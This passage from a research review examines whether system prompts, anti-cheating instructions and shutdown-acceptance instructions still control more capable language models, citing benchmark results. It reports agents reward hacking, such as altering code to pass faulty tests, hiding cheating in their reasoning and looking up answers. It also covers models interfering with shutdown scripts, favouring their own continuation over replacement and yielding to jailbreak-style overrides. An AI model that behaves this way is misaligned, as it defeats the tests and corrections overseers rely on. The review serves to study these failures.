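The larger model in each pair was only slightly more obedient, but it responded much more to the added emphasis. That difference shrank in longer prompts. When the system message repeated the task as well as the constraint, GPT-4o's obedience fell to 31.3% and GPT-4o-mini's rose to 54.2%. Across all conflict conditions, GPT-4o averaged 40.8% and GPT-4o-mini 45.8%, the reverse of their order in *IHEval*. Llama 70B averaged 16.4% and Llama 8B 10.1%.

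Constraints on length and format make it easy to check which instruction the model followed, but they are an imperfect test of authority. A company that asks for detailed answers may be happy for a user to request a short one. Some of what Geng and colleagues counted as failures would be good service in a real application.

### Newer models are more obedient

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Many newer models do far better. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 scenarios in which a user challenged a system prompt. On average, the models complied with the system prompt 84.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 90.8%, but Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. These were not the newest models available, since the model used as the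 judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, was newer.

The tests differ too much to measure progress exactly, but they offer little support for the idea that system prompts inevitably lose authority as models improve. Model size again explains little of the difference in scores between developers. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95.6%, far above a Qwen model with more than seven times as many parameters.

McCauley and colleagues also tested stronger wording. The basic version of each system prompt stated a rule, and the reinforced version added clauses such as an instruction to ignore any attempt to override it. The table compares the two on 99 scenarios with direct requests to break the rule.

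| Model | Basic rule | Reinforced rule | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 1.6 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 6.9 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 98.8% | 12.0 | 91% |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 19.0 | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 18.5 | 62% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 37.5 | 56% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 14.9 | 69% |

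The extra wording removed a larger share of failures in the most obedient models, though it seems to matter less for them in percentage points because they had few failures left. Two exceptions were Grok 4.20, which did not improve from 96.4%, and GPT-5.2, where the wording removed only 55% of failures.

A third version of the prompt also told the model exactly how to refuse. Average compliance dropped to 85.0%, and DeepSeek's fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. To comply, the model now had to both keep the original rule and give the prescribed refusal, so the drop does not mean that it broke the original rule more often.

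Compliance also varied with the type of rule. Models kept to limits on topic and opinion in 93.8% of cases. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on all tools in only 53.2%. Average compliance fell slightly, from 85.8% when the user directly asked the model to break a rule to 83.1% when the request was indirect, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt forbade the word "example". Grok's compliance fell more, from 96.3% to 86.3%. A model may need to recognize a conflict before it can resolve it correctly.

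### What happens inside the model

A system message usually comes first, and a model might follow it for that reason alone. Balp-Straffon and colleagues separated the effect of order from the effect of the system message's authority by also putting both conflicting instructions in the user's message. If a model follows the first instruction 40% of the time there, and 60% of the time when that instruction is in the system message, using the system message adds 20 percentage points.

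The study tested eight models on 41 pairs of constraints about format, wording and style. When the instructions didn't conflict, every model followed at least 94% of them, whether they were in the system message or the user message. When they did conflict, putting an instruction in the system message rather than the user message changed how often models followed it by −29 to +45 points. Among the three Gemma 4 models, this effect rose with size, from −3 points for E2B to +19 for E4B and +45 for the 31-billion-parameter version.

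Llama 3.1 8B had the value of −29, so a developer would have had more control over it by putting a rule at the start of the user's message than in the system message. When the two messages conflicted, the model followed the system message only 10% of the time, and almost never when the user's message imitated a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its rules. More authoritative wording in the system message hardly affected Llama but raised compliance by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b by 27 points.

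The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to predict which of the conflicting instructions Llama would follow. The probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before Llama had written anything. The best probe was 97% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the type of constraint, the style of wording and which instruction was in which position reached 80%, so the activations contained information about the outcome beyond those features.

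The probe could have picked up which instruction Llama was about to follow, whatever the reason. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge, any model that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases. The probe's result therefore does not show that Llama recognized the system message's authority and chose to ignore it.

Changing the activations gave stronger evidence. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of four conflicts, averaged the probes' directions and added the result to Llama's activations. The share of coherent responses that followed the system message rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The weights had not changed, so the model could follow the system message, but its training had given that message too little influence. Either instruction in a conflict could be the one in the system message, which made eight cases,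 and in two of them the model still almost never followed the system message. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share to only 15.6%.

### Greater capability or a trained character?

A model may fail to take on a persona because it lacks the ability or because its training favors another character. The weak-student test suggests that training is the cause, since the Qwen models gave many more wrong answers when Dong and colleagues strengthened the prompt, and Olmo needed only the plain prompt. Qwen's developer probably did not set out to prevent its models from playing weak students, but training that rewards correct answers could make it hard for a model to give wrong ones, even when a prompt asks for them.

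Claude's resistance to defending government authority looks more like a deliberate result of training. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document about its values, and a model that kept those values under any system prompt would behave much as Claude Sonnet 4 did in English. But in Romanian and Chinese, its answers differed much more between the two personas. Samway and colleagues suggest that Claude's safety training in English may not have fully carried over to other languages. If the resistance came from a generally better understanding of human rights, we would expect it to weaken less in those languages. The evidence is indirect because no one compared Claude with a version that lacked this training.

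A model that resists some personas may still follow system prompts in general. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, kept to the system prompt's limits on topic and opinion in 97.7% of conflicts with users. Both behaviours can result from a single ranking of whose instructions take priority. For example, a model trained to follow OpenAI's *Model Spec* should side with the developer against the user, unless the developer asks for something OpenAI has ruled out. A developer who wanted a debate partner with authoritarian views would see this as a loss of control, while OpenAI would see its own control working as intended.

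This makes trends across generations hard to interpret. If companies give each new model more thorough character training, more capable models will resist more personas even if capability isn't the cause. A better test would give models of several sizes the same character training. Comparisons within model families come closest to this, and none clearly shows resistance growing with size. Persona steerability rose with size in Qwen 2.5, the system message had more influence in larger Gemma 4 models, and the rights prompts had similar effects at every size in three families. But none of these families comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the rights prompts most.

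## Instructions not to cheat

Unlike a persona prompt, which tells a model to speak or argue differently, a guardrail instruction such as "do not cheat" tells it to give up an easier way of finishing a task, possibly one that its training rewarded. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. The model gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as finding the answer to a test question instead of working it out.

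A model that no longer needs advice on arithmetic may still need a rule against cheating, because greater ability also makes it better at finding shortcuts. In this section, Y is the rate of cheating, so a rule that works makes Y(with) smaller than Y(without). The question is whether that drop shrinks as models become more capable.

### The same tasks under three prompts

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Every Model Cheats*. They ran 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity puzzles. In each puzzle, the model must exploit a weakness in a program or a code to recover a hidden string of text, called a flag. The models worked as agents with access to the web, where people have published solutions to these puzzles.

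Each model tried every task once under each of three system prompts:

- The baseline prompt did not mention cheating.
- The standard prompt told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately. It ruled out searching the internet for the solution and taking the flag from the files that ran the test.
- The severe prompt stated that the evaluation was monitored, listed four kinds of prohibited action, and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure even if the flag was correct.

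To detect cheating, Kouremetis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript. A program then searched for signs that Sonnet might have missed. Sonnet rechecked the cases where their results differed, and a person settled any remaining differences. Failed attempts also counted, including searches for a particular puzzle's solution that found nothing.

| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
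|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Tasks passed by any means | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The standard column leaves out Grok 4.20, which ended most of those runs without doing anything.

Both prohibitions reduced cheating, and the severe one removed about three quarters of it. With the severe prompt, honest solutions rose by 8 points, although total passes, which include cheated ones, fell by 5. Some models had been cheating on puzzles they could solve. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks with the baseline prompt, 8 of them honestly, and 20 with the standard prompt, all honestly.

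The severe prompt added a threat, a claim of monitoring and a longer list of prohibited actions at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The baseline gave the models web tools without limiting their use, and 161 of the 167 baseline attempts involved a web search. Those searches broke no stated rule, so some of the drop may have come from models being told the rule.

### Whether stronger models respond more

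The results for individual models are mixed. The last column gives the number of tasks, out of 23, that each model solved without cheating under the severe prompt.

| Model | Attempts, baseline | Attempts, standard | Attempts, severe | Honest solutions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.2% | 34.8% | 26.1% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0.0% | 9 |
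| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 9 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 1 |

Results from the two Claude models suggest that a stronger model responds more to a prohibition. The Gemini results do not support this, because the prompts made no difference to 3.1 Pro and had opposite effects on 3 Flash.

But each percentage is based on only 23 tasks, each run once. Kouremetis and colleagues estimated that two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks, or 17 points, by chance. They based this estimate on whether models passed, so it is only a rough guide to how much cheating rates vary. Haiku's drop from 12 cheating attempts to 8 under the standard prompt is within that range. Gemini 3.1 Pro made three attempts each time, too few to make a reduction easy to detect. The rise for Gemini 3 Flash, from 7 attempts to 16, is larger, but it coincided with unusually long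 sessions and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Opus made no attempts in 23 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

Combining models gives steadier figures. The next table groups all 22 by how many tasks they solved honestly under the severe prompt.

| Honest solutions, severe | Models | Attempts, baseline | Attempts, severe | Proportional reduction |
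|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 17 | 8 | 38.6% | 5.4% | 86% |
| 4 to 9 | 8 | 31.5% | 4.9% | 84% |
| 1 or 2 | 6 | 27.5% | 17.4% | 37% |

The prohibition worked least well on the six weakest models, and beyond that level extra capability made almost no difference. Grok 4.20 accounts for 10 of the weakest group's 24 remaining attempts to cheat, but even without it, the group's reduction is only 46%. The pattern also holds when models are ranked by honest solutions under the baseline prompt, with a reduction of 54% for the eight weakest models and 86% for the other 14.

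This is modest evidence that capability makes prohibitions more effective. Across the 21 models that cheated at baseline, the rank correlation between honest solutions and proportional reduction in cheating is about 0.41, just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06). Five of the eight strongest models are also Claude models, so the difference could reflect Anthropic's training. There is no sign that prohibitions become less effective on stronger models.

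### More inclined to cheat, and easier to stop

A rule's success depends both on how often the model would cheat without it and on how much of that cheating the rule prevents:

residual rate = baseline rate × (1 − proportional reduction)

The residual rate is how often a model still cheats when a rule forbids it. If a new model cheats twice as often as the old one without the rule, the share of cheating that remains under the rule must be half as large for the residual rate to stay the same. A model can therefore become both more inclined to cheat and more responsive to a prohibition, and its residual rate can rise or fall.

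Both outcomes appear among the Claude models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested with the standard prompt.

| Model | Baseline rate | Proportional reduction | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 50% | 21.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 87% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17.4% | 75% | 4.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 56.5% | 69% | 17.4% |

Each new Opus model cheated more than the last when the prompt didn't forbid it, and less when the prompt did. Sonnet 5 also cheated much more than its predecessor without the instruction but was no more responsive to it, so its rate of cheating with the instruction was four times as high. Under the severe prompt, none of the five models attempted to cheat on more than one task. Neighboring Opus models differ by only two to five tasks, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single difference.

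Newer models do not always cheat more when given no instruction against it. GPT-5.5's baseline rate was 21.7%, compared with 56.5% for GPT-5.4. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar improvement. On coding problems with no honest solution, an instruction against hacking lowered the cheating rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and from 45.0% to 37.5% for the earlier Opus 4.6, so the instruction had a larger effect on the newer model. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, the instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

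### "Don't cheat!"

The baseline rate of cheating matters most when nobody has thought to write a rule against it. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat this as the normal situation in *CHEATBENCH*. For example, an employer who sets a writing test does not list every form of plagiarism. They also argue that an explicit ban turns a test of honesty into a test of instruction-following and hints that someone is checking.

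The benchmark covers ten categories of work, including mathematical research, creative writing, software and board games. A typical task gives an agent a hard assignment in a setting that implies independent work, such as a job interview or a contest, and includes a clue that leads to a shortcut. An agent that notices the clue is counted as cheating only if it uses it. One category instead measures how far an agent shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinions or interests. Across all ten categories, the nine agents in the main comparison scored between 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 78% (Grok 4.7).

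Phan and colleagues then added a reminder to the prompts for four agents, either "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" or "Don't cheat!"

| Agent | No reminder | Own-work reminder | "Don't cheat!" | Reduction with "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 94% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 16.3% | 13.1% | 72% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 54% |
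| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 79.6% | 58.9% | 21% |

Astra and Fable cheated about equally often without a reminder, but with a two-word reminder, Fable cheated almost five times as often as Astra, a difference that a test without reminders would have missed.

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. Almost all of the increase came from knowledge work, where its cheating rate rose from 40% to 100%. In most other categories, the rate was already at or near 100%. The agent may have treated a competitor's document as reference material for work that was still its own, though nobody tested this. The instruction "Don't cheat!" cut its cheating rate from 100% to 0% in a drawing contest but left it at 100% in mathematics. Most categories contain only 10 to 40 tasks, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

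In one case, a general reminder worked on Astra where a specific rule had not. The original prompt for timed interviews that tested rote calculation already banned computing with code, but Astra cheated in every episode. With either reminder, it cheated in 5% of episodes. Some of the original cheating may not have broken the ban, because looking up the answers also counted as cheating.

The reminders may work partly by making agents suspect they are being tested. But agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6% of episodes, compared with 62.3% for other agents. This correlation may not be causal, because finding the planted clue gives an agent both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat.

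### Older models on the same tasks

Phan and colleagues also compared three newer models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol) with two older ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) on 69 matched tasks from four environments. The newer models found more of the planted clues, which reflects greater ability and gave them more chances to take shortcuts. They also acted on a larger share of the clues they found, which suggests that they were more willing to take shortcuts.

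The change was much larger for Google's models than for OpenAI's. The average of the published rates for the four environments, not restricted to matched tasks, rose from 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only from 56% for GPT-5 to about 61% for Astra. In creative writing, GPT-5 cheated on 95% of tasks and Astra on 35%.

CheatBench shows that the inclination to cheat has tended to rise, but it can't show whether responsiveness to the reminders rose too, because the older models never received them. The baseline also depends on the harness. Muse Spark averaged 41.6% over the nine agent categories in its developer's own harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one.

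### When the instructions conflict

Prohibitions can fail because a model misinterprets what they cover, or can present a violation as a misinterpretation. Researchers can study this using coding tasks with faulty tests, where the agent cannot both do what the task describes and pass the tests.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written specification. An agent that follows the specification must fail the altered tests, so any pass counts as cheating. They wrote four prompts, all of which forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the second dropped the demand to pass them. The third asked the agent to point out flawed tests and said that a correct program mattered more than passing the tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain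 the flaw, and not to shape its code around the tests.

On 103 short programming problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with the looser prompts and 1% with the strictest. OpenAI's o3 went from over 85% to 33%. The stricter wording made no significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems. On 349 tasks from larger software projects, however, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with a strict prompt, compared with 66% with a loose one, and Claude Opus 4.1 went from 55% to 50%. Stricter prompts therefore cut GPT-5's cheating by about 99% on the short problems but only 18% on the larger projects, so a model's responsiveness can vary with the task.

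A contradiction is probably easier to recognize in a single function than in a large project. In one of the larger tasks, Opus 4.1 justified obeying a faulty test by citing compatibility with older software, and the earlier Claude Opus 4, which was monitoring for cheating, accepted the excuse. Cheating also fell when agents could end the task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less.

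Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, borrowed this design for an experiment based on theories of human crime. Seven models worked on 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification, stated that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, and forbade it to modify the test file. Half of the episodes added a note that a human auditor would review every file change. A later set of episodes replaced this note with instructions that the specification took priority and that the agent should leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, which would be an acceptable outcome.

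| Model | Original prompt | With the auditor note | With the priority stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The auditor note affected only two models, and its overall effect was not statistically significant in Ozer and Nti's preregistered five-model analysis. Stating the priority eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes. In the matching episodes without that statement, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

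These models were able to comply, and the original prompt had left them to decide which of two instructions took priority. Phan and colleagues raise a similar objection to ImpossibleBench, where an agent might think it should fix a broken test. But honest misreading does not explain all of the cheating. In 97% of the cheating episodes, the model's reasoning recognized the conflict, and in 34% it described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Only 30% of the reports to the user explained the conflict clearly.

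Besides settling a priority, the added text included an instruction not to change the code to fit the faulty test, which was the shortcut most agents had taken, and an honest way to finish. The experiment did not test these parts separately. Developers also usually couldn't write such a precise instruction, because they would need to know in advance where the task is broken.

Rewording a prompt can reduce cheating even when the new wording doesn't forbid it. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess experiment in which the original prompt told the agent that the aim was to measure its ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which no agent can do by its own play. When they changed the stated aim to measuring its chess ability "with other players", the share of games with cheating fell from 90% to 15% for Astra and from 30% to 0% for Fable, over 20 games each.

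Asking models about their intentions is a poor substitute for such tests. When Ozer and Nti gave GPT-5.6 Sol 200 hypothetical dilemmas, it never chose a shortcut, but it cheated in 86% of the coding episodes.

### Habits learned from rewards

The severe prompt that Kouremetis and colleagues used was hard to misunderstand, but models still attempted to cheat in 43 of 506 runs. In seven of those 43 runs, the model explicitly mentioned the prohibition before breaking it.

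One explanation is that training reinforced cheating. Developers train coding agents by reinforcement learning, often rewarding them for passing a set of tests, so cheating is rewarded too if it passes the tests. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models received coding training with system prompts that described ways to cheat and ranged from requesting cheating to prohibiting it. The prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating, but all four models still learned to cheat, and their written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. Each rewarded shortcut changes the weights slightly further toward cheating, while the prohibition in the prompt stays the same.

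In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) argues that the same process explains the behavior of commercial models, and that cheating is a learned shortcut rather than a sign of intelligence. Gui placed agents in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for it, mostly on the hardest problems. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because an agent that had never practised searching for answers might still reason its way to doing so.

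*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reaches a compatible conclusion from cybersecurity tests. Every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some described it as allowed, which may reflect real misunderstanding.

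Cheating can be measured more cleanly in games, because their rules are clear and a program can detect violations. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and automatically recorded whether an agent used them. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played three single-player puzzles ten times under each of three kinds of prompt. The first told them only to win, the second also told them to follow the rules, and the third forbade hacks and unintended behaviors. All five models cheated less with each stricter prompt, but all still cheated sometimes under the outright ban.

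Threats had much less effect than rules. Telling the models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under that pressure. (Whether models obey an instruction to accept shutdown is a separate question.)

Roth and colleagues also found that models generally cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Greater capability could therefore both raise the baseline rate, because a stronger model finds more shortcuts, and lower it, because fewer tasks are hard enough for the model to need one. In a wider comparison of 12 models on 21 games, these effects roughly cancelled out. Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model when playing honestly, cheated in 9.0% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest, cheated in 9.5%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, at 28.5%.

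Some prompts barely reduce cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning assignments with optional shortcuts, and judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. A prompt meant to make the agents mindful of valid results lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In the cybersecurity tasks, the severe prompt reduced Opus 4.6's attempts from seven to one, so the weak result on machine-learning assignments does not mean that it ignores prohibitions in general.

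### Shortcuts the rule does not mention

Agents can obey a rule against one form of cheating and still cheat in another way. Ozer and Nti's prompt forbade agents to modify the test file. In 440 of the 467 cheating episodes, agents left that file alone and changed their own program to satisfy the faulty test. GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash never modified the test file, so they followed the rule perfectly by the compliance measure, even though they cheated in most of their episodes.

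Models differ in how they get around the same ban. In ImpossibleBench's larger projects, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, in open violation of the prompt. GPT-5 and o3 also used several methods that did not change the tests. Making the test files read-only prevented the edits but did not block these other methods, which is one limit on enforcing a rule through permissions.

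Every prompt in these studies contained the ban, so the results don't show that it caused agents to switch methods. Kouremetis and colleagues included a condition without a ban and found such a shift. Attempts that involved searching the web fell from 161 with the baseline prompt to 25 with the severe one, while attempts to get the answer from the test's own infrastructure rose from 15 to 20. Seven models tried to get the answer from the infrastructure under the severe prompt but not under the baseline one.

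Both prohibitions also ruled out the infrastructure route, so this was a move towards another listed shortcut, which the prompt suppressed less well. The rise of five attempts is also small enough to be chance. Even if all 20 infrastructure attempts under the severe prompt had replaced web searches, they would offset only 15% of the 136 searches that stopped.

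## Instructions to accept shutdown and avoid self-preservation

An instruction to accept shutdown may require a model to leave its task unfinished, unlike a rule against cheating, which still lets it finish the task honestly. Some writers on AI risk expect capable models to resist shutdown because an agent can achieve very little once it is switched off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying on, acquiring resources and avoiding supervision. If these writers are right, models should resist instructions to accept shutdown more strongly as they become more capable.

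### Opposite instructions within one model family

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) looked for this resistance in six versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, made up of three types in two sizes, 4 and 30 billion parameters. The Base models were trained only to continue text. The Instruct models were also trained to follow instructions, and the Thinking models were also trained to reason at length.

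The test used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that give a model an opening to avoid shutdown, copy itself, deceive its supervisors or do something similar. Hoscilowicz added one of two short suffixes to each prompt. One encouraged the model to put uninterrupted completion of its objective first and to preserve its ability to act. The other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and self-replication, and required the model to comply with overrides. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed the unwanted conduct. The steerability gap is a behavioural shift between opposite prompts:

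gap = rate with the encouraging suffix − rate with the forbidding suffix

| Model | Encouraging suffix | Forbidding suffix | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 4B | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| Base 30B | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| Instruct 4B | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| Instruct 30B | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| Thinking 4B | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| Thinking 30B | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

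The gap grew with size in the Instruct models but shrank in the Thinking and Base models. Post-training affected the gap more than size did, since all four Instruct and Thinking models had gaps above 67 points and both Base models had gaps below 43.

Hoscilowicz notes that the larger Instruct and Thinking models misbehaved less than the smaller ones under the forbidding suffix, but the differences amount to only a few responses. The paper describes 76 scenarios, yet every percentage for these four models matches a whole number of responses out of 71. If the denominator is 71, the smaller Instruct model misbehaved in three responses (4.23%) and the larger in two (2.82%). The Thinking models' drop from seven responses to three could also easily be chance (p ≈ 0.33). Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into differences of a few percentage points.

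The evidence that the Instruct gap grew is not much stronger. The gap grew by eight responses, or 11 points, with a standard error of about 8 points. Seven of those eight responses came from the encouraging suffix. The larger model misbehaved more often when the prompt invited it to, which does not help a developer who wants a model to accept shutdown.

The Base figures are even less reliable because the rates exclude gibberish and other unusable output. The 4B model's 65.91% is consistent with 29 of 44 responses, which would mean that more than a third of its output was unusable.

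Even so, the suffixes clearly had a very large effect on the models with instruction training. It is less clear how much of this effect came from the prohibition, because Hoscilowicz reports no rates without a suffix. Some of the good behaviour was refusal to engage. With the forbidding suffix, Instruct 30B refused 14 of the 71 scenarios and Instruct 4B refused four. The models also only described what they would do and had no opportunity to do it.

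### An instruction to accept replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same kinds of model with and without an instruction. Each of its 1,000 scenarios gave benchmark scores for a deployed system and a slightly better candidate to replace it. A model considered the same scores twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. It counted as self-preserving if it recommended keeping the deployed system in the first role but replacing it in the second. A model that thought the improvement too small in both roles did not count.

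| Qwen3 30B version | No instruction | Told to accept replacement | Reduction in points | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 76.6% | 32.1% | 44.5 | 58% |
| Thinking | 33.2% | 3.2% | 30.0 | 90% |

The instruction reduced self-preserving answers by more percentage points in the Instruct version, but by a larger share in the Thinking version. The Thinking version's starting rate varied widely between runs (standard deviation of about 15 points). A general reminder to be honest, helpful and harmless made almost no difference to either version. Adding to the prompt that this was an evaluation lowered the Thinking version's rate by 13.5 points, so some of its compliance may depend on cues that it is being tested.

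Across 23 models, the rate of self-preserving answers correlated only weakly with capability, at about −0.2 with scores on the GPQA science questions in the published figures. GPT-5.2 had the highest science score and a rate of 61.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored almost as high, had a rate of 3.5%.

These answers may not reflect a wish to survive. The prompt gave the model a role with an interest in the outcome, and persona prompts can make models argue for positions in which they have no stake. A low rate can reflect poor judgment. When Migliarini and colleagues used real benchmark results and each model's own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores.

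### Palisade's shutdown test

Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether models would interfere with a shutdown. The model solves simple math problems and runs a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it receives a message that the next request will shut down the machine. The model can make the request and lose the chance to finish, or it can interfere with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

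In Palisade's first results, announced in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the prompt gave no instruction about shutdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Latest OpenAI models ‘sabotaged a shutdown mechanism’ despite commands to the contrary*. Adding the sentence "please allow yourself to be shut down" reduced this to 7 of 100, a drop of about 91%, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. With the same instruction, interference fell from 9 runs to none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 3 to none for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's codex-mini still interfered in 12 runs with the instruction, more than o3 did.

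Critics objected that the models had received conflicting orders, since they couldn't both finish the problems and accept shutdown. Palisade then wrote clearer shutdown instructions. One told the model to allow shutdown even if it had not completed the task. The strongest added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports the full study, which covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. ScienceAlert reports that eight of the models interfered with shutdown at least once in 1,000 runs when they had no instruction to allow it, and six did so even with that instruction. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless the prompt told them not to.

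Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives rates of shutdown interference for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, which he describes as the three most capable models in the study. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, they interfered in 88% to 95% of runs. The plain instruction in the user's message lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but it reduced Grok 4's rate much less.

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs with interference |
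|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Allow shutdown | 72% |
| Allow it even if the task is unfinished | 67% |
| Allow it before any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown, placed in the system prompt | 97% |

The plain instruction removed only 22% of Grok 4's interference with shutdown, while the strongest removed 98%. Someone who tried only the first two versions would probably have concluded that prompts could not change the model's behavior.

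The last row is the strangest because developers intend the system prompt to outrank the user's message, yet Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 97% of trials (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%), more often than it did without any instruction. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar reversal in conflicts over format and wording.

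These results don't closely track capability. Without an instruction, Grok 3 never interfered with shutdown, while its successor, Grok 4, usually did. But o3 and GPT-5 interfered about as often as Grok 4, and a one-sentence instruction almost eliminated their interference. As with cheating, how often a model misbehaves without an instruction poorly predicts how well the instruction works.

### Why models interfered

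*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, by Gerson and Aditya, lists three possible causes of Palisade's result: self-preservation, a learned tendency to complete tasks at all costs, and unclear instructions. Each would have different consequences for stronger models. If the instructions were unclear, clearer ones should solve the problem, but they might do less against self-preservation or a tendency that training keeps reinforcing.

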